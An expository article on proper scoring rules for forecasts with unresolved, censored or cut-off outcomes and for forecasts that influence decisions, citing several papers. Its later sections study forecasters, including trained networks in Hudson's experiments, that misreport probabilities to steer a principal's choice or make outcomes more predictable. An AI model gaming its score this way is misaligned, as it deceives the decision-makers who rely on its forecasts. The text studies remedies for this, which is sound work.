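A forecasting site may annul a question because its wording is ambiguous, and a patient may leave a medical study before the outcome is observed. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that about 8% of Metaculus questions have historically been annulled, compared with an estimated 3.9% of the questions its own system wrote. The simplest response is to score only the questions that resolve, meaning those whose outcome the scorer learns, but this can change what the log score elicits.

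### Scoring only resolved questions

Let r_k be the probability that the question resolves when outcome k occurs. If the scorer leaves out unresolved questions, the expected loss is

−Σ p_k r_k ln q_k

The weights p_k r_k add up to the overall probability of resolution. Dividing by that total turns the weights into a probability distribution, so by Gibbs' inequality the best report is

q_k = p_k r_k / (p_1 r_1 + … + p_K r_K)

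This is the probability of outcome k given that the question resolves. Suppose that outcomes 1 and 2 of the running example resolve 90% of the time and outcome 3 only 30% of the time. The products of probability and resolution rate are 0.45, 0.27 and 0.06, which sum to 0.78, so the best report is about (0.577, 0.346, 0.077). On resolved questions its expected loss is 0.882, against 0.940 for the honest report. Asking more questions does not reduce the bias, because it is the same in every question.

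Late answers cause the same bias if the scorer computes the final scores before they arrive. The rates 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 could describe the first month of a contest in which outcome 3 takes longer to confirm. If every answer eventually arrives, the scorer can avoid the bias by waiting for all of them.

The best report equals p only if r_k is the same for every possible outcome. The same argument applies at each value x of the forecaster's information, so the score elicits P(Y | X, resolved), which equals P(Y | X) only if resolution is independent of the outcome given X. This condition is coarsening at random again, since leaving a question unresolved is equivalent to observing only that the outcome lies in the outcome set.

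Resolution may still depend on x, but then a single forecast for all contexts is skewed toward those that resolve more often. Suppose that 90% of questions resolve in context A and 30% in B, where A and B are the two equally likely contexts from before, with distributions (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). Three quarters of the resolved questions come from A, so the best single forecast for resolved questions is (0.6, 0.25, 0.15), while the best for all questions is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

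At Metaculus' historical rate of 8% unresolved questions, missing outcomes can shift the best report moderately. If an event has a probability of 0.2, the best report on the resolved questions ranges from 0.130, if the event happened in all of the missing cases, to 0.217, if it happened in none.

In the worst case, the fact that a question resolved reveals its answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes tests that ask a language model past questions and keep only those that resolved within a certain period. A question such as whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can resolve by January 2024 only if the answer is yes. A forecaster who knows how the testers chose the questions can therefore report a probability of 1. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had this flaw.

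### Inverse-probability weighting

One repair is to give more weight to outcomes that resolve less often. When outcome k occurs and the question resolves, the scorer multiplies the log loss by 1/r_k. Both events happen together with probability p_k r_k, so r_k cancels and the expected loss is again −Σ p_k ln q_k. In the example, the weights are 1.11 for outcomes 1 and 2 and 3.33 for outcome 3, and the honest report again has the lowest expected loss.

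The scorer has to know the resolution rates, and the rate must be positive for every possible outcome. If outcome 3 never resolves, no weight can correct for this, and the best report is (0.625, 0.375, 0). If the scorer believes that r_3 is 0.4 when it is really 0.3, the best report is (0.526, 0.316, 0.158).

Resolved questions alone are not enough to determine the rates. They give only the products 0.45, 0.27 and 0.06, and a true distribution of (0.577, 0.346, 0.077) with a resolution rate of 0.78 for every outcome would produce the same data. Statisticians therefore often assume that the rate depends only on x, which lets them estimate it. *Navigated Weighting to Improve Inverse Probability Weighting for Missing Data Problems* (2020) calls the weighted data a "pseudo-population", which stands in for the complete data, and requires a positive chance of observation at every x.

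Under that assumption, a forecaster who makes a separate forecast for each x doesn't need the weights, because all outcomes at a given x get the same weight. The weights matter when one forecast or one restricted model has to cover several contexts. With weights of 1/0.9 in context A and 1/0.3 in context B, the best single forecast is again (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

The weights also make the score noisier. For an honest forecaster in the running example, the standard deviation of the loss on one question rises from 0.36 with complete data to 1.19 with weighting. The scorer therefore needs more than ten times as many questions to measure the average loss as precisely.

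### Adding "unresolved" as an outcome

The scorer can also ask for the probability that the question will not resolve by a fixed date. There are then four possible outcomes, exactly one of which always occurs, and their true distribution is (0.45, 0.27, 0.06, 0.22). The log loss is strictly proper for forecasts over these four outcomes, and the scorer doesn't need to know the resolution rates.

However, the forecaster now reports 0.06, the probability that outcome 3 occurs and the question resolves, rather than the probability that outcome 3 occurs. A recipient who doesn't know the resolution rates can conclude only that outcome 3 has a probability between 0.06 and 0.28, because it might account for none or all of the 0.22 probability that the question doesn't resolve. A recipient who knows that r_3 is 0.3 can divide 0.06 by 0.3 to get the probability of outcome 3, which is 0.2.

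### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks how likely the outcomes are if some condition C holds, and the scorer annuls it if C fails. Here the scorer leaves questions out on purpose. The expected loss is

P(C) × L(P(Y | C), q)

so if P(C) is positive, the unique best report is P(Y | C). But P(C) also multiplies the cost of every error. Suppose that the outcomes have probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) if C holds, and a client pays £100 per nat. Reporting (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) costs the forecaster £4.75 on average if C is certain, and less than 5 pence if C has a 1% chance. Few people would do an hour's research for that.

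The client can restore the incentive by multiplying the payment by 1/P(C). Unlike the weights for missing outcomes, this factor need not be accurate. It is the same for every outcome, and any positive factor fixed in advance leaves the score strictly proper. But a factor of 100 means paying £10,000 per nat in the rare cases when C holds, and a risk-averse forecaster may no longer report honestly. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) applies the same weighting to forecasts of what would follow each of several actions, including when the forecast influences the choice of action. The weighted score is strictly proper if every action has a positive probability, and the paper gives a counterexample in which an action has zero probability.

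P(Y | C) describes the cases in which C comes about in the ordinary way, which can differ from what would happen if someone brought C about. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gives the example of 500 batteries, some of which technicians charged slowly. Of the slowly charged batteries, 59.8% kept most of their capacity, so a conditional question about a slowly charged battery elicits 0.598. If the technicians had charged all 500 slowly, the figure would have been only 52.6%, because the batteries they did charge slowly came mostly from a newer and better production line.

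### Right censoring

In medical studies the outcome is often the time until an event, such as a relapse. If follow-up ends first, the analyst knows only that the event had not happened by then. Statisticians call this right censoring.

Suppose patients relapse in year 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and a random half of those who haven't relapsed leave the study after the first year. If the analyst drops everyone who left before relapsing, the forecast that scores best is (0.667, 0.2, 0.133). If the analyst counts each departure as a relapse in year 1, the forecast that scores best is (0.75, 0.15, 0.10). Both methods make relapses look earlier than they are.

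The censored log loss scores a forecast using what was observed. If the event happens at time t during follow-up, the loss is −ln f(t), where f(t) is the forecast's probability density at t, or its probability for year t if time is recorded in whole years. If follow-up ends at time c without the event, the loss is −ln S(c), where S(c) is the forecast probability that the event happens after c.

Suppose the study follows a patient until a fixed time c. The possible results are an event at each of the times up to c and no event by c. Exactly one of these results occurs, so they form an outcome set, and the censored log loss is the ordinary log loss on that set. By Gibbs' inequality, the expected loss is lowest when the forecast gives each result its true probability. If the distribution of event times is the same for every c, the true forecast minimizes the expected loss for every c, and therefore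 also on average over c.

Rindt, Hu and colleagues give this proof for continuous time in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021). They also show that several popular scores for survival forecasts, including a version of the CRPS, are not proper. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) proves that the censored log loss is strictly proper if event and censoring times are independent and continuous. It also constructs wrong forecasts that score better than the true one under the ordinary negative log-likelihood.

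The theorem lets both times range from zero to infinity, so some follow-up lasts beyond any given date. Real studies end, and in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) work out what a score can still elicit when they do. Their method, which applies to any proper score, censors the forecast at the censoring time c, just as the data are censored, and then scores the result. When the event happens at time t, the analyst may know only that follow-up would have lasted at least until t, so the method averages the score over the possible censoring times. Averaging doesn't change the log loss, because it equals −ln f(t) at all of those times. For the Brier score, averaging gives a standard form of inverse-probability weighting, up to a factor that doesn't depend on the forecast.

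The main proposition of Jonkers and colleagues assumes that event time and censoring time are independent given X, and that the scorer uses the true distribution of censoring times. A forecast's expected loss then exceeds that of the true distribution by the average, over censoring times, of the divergence between the two distributions after both are cut off at the censoring time. This divergence is never negative, so the score is proper. If the original score is strictly proper, a forecast can match the true distribution's expected loss only if it gives the correct probability of an event by time t for every t that follow-up has a positive chance of lasting beyond. They call these times the identifiable region.

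The data cannot distinguish forecasts that differ only beyond that region. If every patient leaves after year 1, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) get the same score. Similarly, a study that follows patients for two years cannot test a forecast of five-year risk.

The independence assumption fails if patients leave because they feel worse. Suppose 80% of those who would relapse in year 2 leave after year 1, but only 20% of those who would relapse in year 3 do. The best forecast becomes (0.5, 0.136, 0.364), which makes relapses look later than they are. Jonkers and colleagues note that one generally cannot detect this distortion from the data, and that recording when everyone left does not make the assumption true.

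### Weights computed from the forecast

Yanagisawa's *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) extends four proper scores to censored data. Some of these extensions need weights that depend on the true distribution of event times, which the forecaster is trying to predict. One shortcut is to compute the weights from the forecast itself.

Jonkers and colleagues tested this shortcut in four simulated settings with 1,000 cases each. The table shows the average log-type loss of the true forecast, then that of the best competing forecast. Lower losses are better, and they can be negative because densities can exceed 1.

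| Setting | Weights from the forecast | Weights from the truth | Censored log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed follow-up | 0.984, rival 0.980 | 0.984, rival 0.986 | 0.381, rival 0.404 |
| Random follow-up | 1.516, rival 1.517 | 1.516, rival 1.519 | 0.735, rival 0.770 |
| Follow-up that depends on X | 0.909, rival 0.906 | 0.909, rival 0.910 | 0.345, rival 0.369 |
| Stress test | 0.693, rival 0.672 | 0.693, rival 1.424 | −0.205, rival 0.083 |

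When the weights come from the forecast, a false forecast scores better than the true one in three of the four settings, but the censored log loss ranks the true forecast first in all four.

Some of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but a simplified version of the stress test shows that the fault is real. Suppose an event comes early or late with equal probability, and follow-up ends before either in 60% of cases. The shortcut fills in each missing outcome using the forecast's own probabilities, so the average loss on these cases is the entropy of the forecast, which a forecaster can lower by sounding more certain. The true forecast, (0.5, 0.5), has an expected loss of 0.693, while (0.165, 0.835) has one of 0.665. Under the censored log loss, each missing case has a loss of −ln 1 = 0 whatever the forecast.

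Weights based on the censoring distribution don't have this fault, but they can still be wrong. When Jonkers and colleagues deliberately used a censoring model that ignored X, their Brier score in one test was better for a slightly wrong forecast than for the true one (0.1273 versus 0.1279, where lower is better). The censored log loss avoids this risk because it needs no weights.

### Forecasts cut off before the outcome

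Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, consider an AI agent that reports, at each step of a task, the probability that it will eventually succeed. If the outcome becomes known, the scorer can add up the log losses of all the reports, with fixed positive weights. The unique report that minimizes the expected total loss at each step is the probability of success given everything that has happened so far.

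A limit on the number of steps may stop a run before the outcome occurs. Two forecasting methods that agree until the cutoff and differ only after it then produce the same data and receive the same score. Raghu and colleagues conclude that no score can be strictly proper for the unobserved tail without further information about that tail.

The scorer can still score the steps before the cut-off by averaging the losses for success and failure with weights s and 1 − s, where s is the probability of success at the cut-off. Raghu and colleagues prove that this average loss is strictly proper for the observed steps, provided that the stop itself gives no information about the outcome. With a computer agent, the scorer can estimate s by continuing the run many times from the cut-off.

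An easier alternative is to count every cut-off run as a failure, but this elicits the probability that the agent finishes in time and succeeds. Suppose 53% of runs finish in time and 80% of those succeed, while 30% of the cut-off runs would have succeeded with more steps. The true probability of success is 0.565. Counting cut-off runs as failures elicits 0.424, and leaving them out elicits 0.8.

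Raghu and colleagues used this substitute on WebShop, a test in which agents shop online. Of 308 runs, 145 reached the step limit. The average log score was −0.816 on the completed runs alone and −0.657 with the cut-off runs included as failures. The score rose because the agent mostly gave low probabilities of success and the cut-off runs were assumed to be failures, so the increase is not evidence of better forecasts. Leaving out the cut-off runs would also mislead. They were three times as long as the completed runs, which suggests harder tasks, yet the agent was almost equally confident in both groups.

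### Variables that nobody ever observes

Some quantities never appear in any data, such as what a person intended or whether a witness was careful. The log loss on the data can determine their probabilities only through a model that links them to something observed.

Suppose 65% of news sources are careful and are right 85% of the time, while careless sources are right 55% of the time. A report from a randomly chosen source is correct with probability 0.745. That probability would be the same if 50% of sources were careful and they were right 94% of the time. With one report from each source, both descriptions have an expected log loss of 0.568, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

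If we know that the two accuracies are 85% and 55%, only a share of 65% fits. Three reports from each source would also be enough to determine the share, along with both accuracies, if there are two kinds of source and their errors are independent. But the data would not show which group to call "careful", and a model with a range of accuracies instead of two could fit equally well.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose an AI system that assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language, including statements about things nobody can observe. They require a training objective whose unique minimiser is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior and the data by Bayes' rule. Gibbs' inequality guarantees that the log loss has a unique minimum only for the outcomes the loss scores. The requirement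 extends uniqueness to every question someone might put to the system, but it doesn't provide a formula for the objective.

For unobserved variables, the prior can make the answer unique. Suppose the prior gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a 65% share of careful sources over a 50% share, with the accuracies above. The posterior mean share is 63.5%, even after a million reports, each from a different source, because the reports are equally likely under both descriptions. With even prior odds, the posterior mean would be 57.5%.

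Bengio and colleagues also require that, when the data record that someone asserted a claim, the model include the claim's truth among the possible explanations of the assertion. They point out that fitting the observed statements without such hidden variables would give no training signal about whether the claims are true.

Although nobody can compare a probability for a hidden variable with its outcome, we can check whether a forecaster's probabilities agree with each other. By the law of total probability,

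P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z)

where z runs over the possible values of the hidden variable. Potash used this to test seven language models in October 2026. In one item, sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the hidden variable is whether one of them, a gazette, is careful. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, which gives 0.307 overall. Potash asked for each number separately and compared the model's direct answer for the plant with the one implied by its other answers.

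The average gap ranged from 0.08 in log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5, or about 2 and 9 percentage points near a probability of one half. Some of the gap was noise from the wording of the questions, but Potash detected gaps in four models that persisted across three wordings. These estimates are imprecise because they come from only 83 comparisons per model.

Potash built the items with known answers, so the gaps could also be compared with actual errors. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors (rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62), partly because two answers that disagree cannot both be right. The gap doesn't show which answer to trust. When it was large, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28% for Haiku.

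A forecaster can also pass the test and be wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives the gazette a 0.5 chance of being careful and keeps the correct values of 0.114 and 0.374. The probability of the plant closing that is consistent with these answers is 0.244, but the correct probability is 0.307.

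## What if the forecast affects which outcome is observed?

The proofs of strict propriety hold the true distribution p fixed while the report q varies. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* points out that McCarthy made this assumption explicit in 1956, stating that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. The assumption can fail when people act on forecasts. A forecast may determine which action someone takes, and therefore which outcome people observe. It may also change the outcomes' probabilities directly.

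### Lying to steer a decision

Suppose a principal must choose between actions A and B. A forecaster reports a probability of success for each, and the principal takes the action with the higher forecast. Nobody learns what the other action would have done, so the scorer can apply the log loss only to the forecast for the action taken. The true probabilities of success are 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B.

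| Reports for A and B | Action taken | Expected log loss | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.1 (honest) | A | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 and 0.1 | B | 0.325 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | B | 0.876 | 0.1 |

The forecaster does best by making A look worse than it is. The principal then chooses B, so the false forecast for A is never scored, and the forecast for B is accurate. Making B look better than it is would also change the decision, but the false forecast would then be scored.

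When the forecast for the chosen action is accurate, its expected loss equals the entropy of that action's outcome, so the forecaster prefers the action whose outcome is most predictable. In this example that is B, which nearly always fails. Annulling a conditional question is harmless when the forecaster cannot affect whether its condition holds, but here the forecaster's report determines which question the scorer annuls.

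Other scores have the same fault. Under squared error, for example, the honest report has an expected loss of 0.25 and the lie 0.09. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proves that, under mild conditions, no ordinary score applied to the chosen action's forecast is proper for every way the action might depend on the forecasts.

Paying forecasters for improving on an earlier forecast does not solve the problem. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks likelier to make a profit. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert knows that the solar forecast should be 1/3 and agrees with the wind forecast. If the expert corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses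 wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast has not changed. If the expert also falsely says that wind cannot make a profit, the company chooses solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 under the quadratic score, or 0.231 under the logarithmic score.

### Randomising the decision

The principal can restore the incentive to forecast honestly by choosing an action at random, giving every action a positive probability, and dividing the score by the probability of the action taken. This is inverse-probability weighting applied to actions.

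Let r_a be the probability of taking action a, which may depend on the forecasts. Write p_a for the true distribution of outcomes under that action and q_a for the forecast. If the principal takes action a and outcome k occurs, the loss is −ln q_a(k) / r_a. The expected loss is therefore

Σ r_a × L(p_a, q_a) / r_a = Σ L(p_a, q_a)

where the sums run over all the actions. The probabilities r_a cancel even if they depend on the report, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the decision. By Gibbs' inequality, each remaining term is lowest only at q_a = p_a. The weighted loss is therefore strictly proper for the forecasts of all the actions together.

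In the example, an honest forecast now has an expected loss of 0.693 + 0.325 = 1.018, while reporting 0.05 for A raises it to 1.849. If the principal randomised but did not divide the loss by the probability of the chosen action, the false forecast could still have the lower expected loss. For example, if the principal took the action with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other 5%, the unweighted loss would be 0.675 for the honest forecast and 0.385 for the false one.

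The principal cannot exclude an action altogether and still elicit an honest forecast for it. If B has no chance of being tried, two forecasters who disagree only about B have the same expected loss from every report, so honesty cannot be the unique best choice for both. Chen and colleagues prove that in a market, every action must have a positive probability whatever the final forecasts are. With a single forecaster, the principal can rule out an action after some forecasts, but arbitrarily close to each of these is a forecast after which every action is possible.

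The drawback is that the principal must sometimes take an action that looks worse. The principal can make this rare, but only by making the payments more extreme.

| Probability of taking B | Overall chance of success | Multiplier on B's loss | Standard deviation of an honest forecaster's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.300 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.480 | 20 | 3.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.496 | 100 | 7.31 |

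If the principal has a 1% chance of taking B, an honest forecaster loses 230 nats when the principal takes B and it succeeds, or about £23,000 at £100 per nat. Forecasters may also doubt the principal's promise to randomise, especially if the worse action would be a disaster. But according to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), they don't need to know the exact probabilities, only to trust that every action has some chance of being taken.

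*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes using information from other participants as a stand-in for the unobserved outcome, to avoid randomising.

### Paying for a good result

If the principal mainly wants to know what to do, a simpler method is to ask one expert for a recommendation and pay the expert a share of the profit. The expert then wants the same result as the principal, who can follow the advice every time.

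*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* shows that the principal can also elicit an honest forecast for the recommended action by adding a small proper score. Suppose the forecaster receives 1 for a success, plus 0.3 times a score equal to 1 minus the squared error. In the example, the forecaster earns 0.725 on average by being honest and at most 0.373 by steering the principal to B. The score can add no more than 0.3, which is less than the difference of 0.4 between the two actions' chances of success, so the forecaster can never expect to earn more from the worse action. The principal has to know a lower bound on that difference. The plain logarithmic score does not work here because its penalties have no limit.

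This method gives no reliable information about B. It also requires the principal to put a value on each outcome, which is harder when the outcomes are more complicated than success and failure.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, uses competition instead. Two or more forecasters each report on every action, and each receives their own score on the action taken minus the average score of the others. With two forecasters and the logarithmic score, forecaster 1 receives

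ln q_1(k) − ln q_2(k)

when outcome k occurs, where q_1 and q_2 are their forecasts for the action taken. Forecaster 2 receives the negative of this. The payments always sum to zero, so a more predictable action no longer benefits both forecasters.

The principal considers only the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best. Suppose both forecasters know the true probabilities. If both are honest, the principal takes A and each expects to receive zero. If only forecaster 1 reports 0.05 for A, the principal uses forecaster 2's honest 0.5 and still takes A, and forecaster 1 expects to lose 0.830. If both report 0.05, the principal takes B and both expect zero, but either could gain 0.830 by reporting honestly. A forecaster who overstates B by reporting 0.6 against an honest rival expects to lose 0.551.

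Hudson proves that this works in general if all the forecasters know the true distributions. In every equilibrium, meaning a set of reports where no forecaster can raise their expected score by changing only their own report, the principal takes the best action and every forecaster reports honestly on that action. Hudson also shows that, among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scores of this kind can achieve this for every set of preferences the principal might have.

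The scheme does not elicit the probabilities for the actions not taken. In the example, the forecasters can report anything from about 0.001 to just under 0.5 for B without giving anyone a reason to change their report. If forecaster 1 reported less than 0.001, forecaster 2 could report slightly more than 0.5, cause the principal to take B, and win on average. The limits depend on the score. Under squared error, even a report of zero for B could leave no one with a reason to change their report.

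A principal who wants honest forecasts for more actions can combine competition with randomisation. Hudson proves that the principal then needs to randomise only among actions they would be willing to try if they knew the truth, so they don't have to risk a catastrophe.

The assumption of shared knowledge is important because, without it, a forecaster can gain by misreporting. Suppose both forecasters know that A succeeds with probability 0.5. Forecaster 1 also knows that B succeeds with probability 0.4, but forecaster 2 believes the probability is 0.1. If both are honest, the principal takes A and neither gains. If forecaster 1 reports 0.51 for B, the principal takes B, and forecaster 1 expects to gain 0.287 because 0.51 is still closer to the true probability than forecaster 2's report. The forecaster with private knowledge steers the principal towards the action where that knowledge brings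 the largest expected gain. Hudson leaves the case of unequal information to future work.

Hudson tested the idea on neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the context. Another network, with random weights, set the true probabilities. The principal had random preferences and was more likely to choose actions with higher expected value. Hudson trained the forecasting networks on log loss, accounting for how a forecast changed the principal's choice. Ordinary training produced the most accurate forecasts for the actions taken, but accuracy across all eight actions rose early and then fell sharply, and the principal's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy rose and the principal's results kept improving.

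In another experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate the principal. Competition between two slightly different versions of the same network removed this behaviour faster and more completely than training that ignored the forecast's influence. Competition between identical copies did about as well as that training. These results support the basic incentive argument, but they don't test the case where forecasters know very different things, since the competitors were versions of one network. The main experiments also didn't test the rule of always taking the best-looking action, because the principal chose at random.

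### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also change the probabilities themselves. Let f(q) be the true distribution of outcomes when the forecaster publishes q. A forecast is self-confirming if f(q) = q, so that it is accurate once people have reacted to it. The expected log loss is now

L(f(q), q) = entropy of f(q) + D(f(q), q)

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Gibbs' inequality still says that the divergence is lowest, at zero, when the forecast is self-confirming. But the entropy now depends on the report, so the forecaster can also lower the loss by making the outcome more predictable.

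In the running example, suppose the true distribution is halfway between (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and whatever the forecaster reports:

f(q) = ½ (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) + ½ q

The only self-confirming forecast is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), but it doesn't have the lowest expected loss.

| Report | Resulting distribution | Entropy | Divergence | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 1.030 | 0 | 1.030 |
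| (0.819, 0.118, 0.063) | (0.660, 0.209, 0.131) | 0.868 | 0.074 | 0.942 |

The exaggerated report is the best available. If the distribution stayed at (0.660, 0.209, 0.131), the forecaster could lower the loss to 0.868 by reporting it. But reporting it would change the distribution again, to about (0.580, 0.254, 0.166).

The KKT proof fails because the derivative has an extra term. Extra probability on outcome k used to lower the expected loss at the rate p_k/q_k. Now it also makes outcome k more likely, so the rate is

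f_k(q)/q_k + ½ ln q_k

At the self-confirming forecast the ratios are all 1, but the extra terms are −0.347, −0.602 and −0.805. Moving 0.01 of probability from outcome 3 to outcome 1 therefore lowers the expected loss by about 0.0046 nats. The penalty for a small inaccuracy grows with the square of its size, while the reduction in loss from influencing the outcome grows in proportion to its size, so some exaggeration lowers the expected loss even when the influence is weak. If the report's weight were a tenth instead of a half, the best report would be about (0.521, 0.293, 0.186).

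The best report usually differs from the distribution it produces. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that if f is smooth and drawn at random from a suitably spread-out distribution, a best report with no zeros has probability zero of being self-confirming. They also simulated 948 random linear influences on five outcomes under the quadratic score. The average distance between the best report and the distribution it produced, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences, was 0.100. In the table above, the distance is 0.196.

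Choosing a different score can help when there are only two outcomes. If the strength of the influence has a known limit, Oesterheld and colleagues can construct a proper score that makes the error as small as they like, but that score's stakes vary exponentially across probabilities, which is hardly practical. They prove that no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes, even with such a limit. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs scores that discourage manipulation in a model of two-outcome forecasts with audits.

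### Several self-confirming forecasts, or none

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a newspaper's forecast affects the chance of a bank run. If the paper reports probability q, the true probability is

q − 1.5 (q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

so forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-confirming. Under log loss, however, the best report is about 0.97, which makes the probability of a run about 0.94. Its expected loss is 0.252, compared with 0.325 for reporting either 0.1 or 0.9. A forecaster who cares only about the score would therefore cause a run that an accurate forecast of 0.1 would probably have avoided.

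One remedy is to hold the distribution fixed while choosing the next forecast. After publishing q, the forecaster observes f(q), reports f(q) as the next forecast, and repeats. Gibbs' inequality applies at each step because the forecaster is fitting data that the new report cannot change. In the three-outcome example, each step halves the distance to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). In the bank example, the forecasts settle at 0.1 if they start below 0.6 and at 0.9 if they start above it, so the first forecast determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

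Another remedy is to score the divergence alone, which removes the reward for predictability. The scorer needs several outcomes produced under the same forecast. For a yes-or-no event with forecast q that happens in a fraction m of n cases, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* uses the estimate

(m − q)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1)

whose average is exactly the squared difference between q and the true probability. A self-confirming forecast, if there is one, therefore has the lowest expected penalty. No such estimate exists for log loss. The average of any estimate from n outcomes is a polynomial in the true probabilities, and the entropy is not a polynomial.

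Neither remedy produces an accurate forecast if no self-confirming forecast exists. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Any forecast above 70% lowers the risk to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%, so every forecast is wrong. Repeated refitting would make the forecast alternate between 90% and 20%. A forecast of exactly 70% has the lowest expected log loss, 0.441, but the unit would then withhold the extra care that would save most of these patients.

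The question has a correct answer again if it asks for the risk under each treatment, which is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. But if the hospital then chooses the treatment with the lower forecast risk, the forecaster can again gain by lying. The expected log loss is 0.325 if patients get no extra care and 0.500 if they do, so the forecaster does best by reporting that extra care would raise the risk above 90%.
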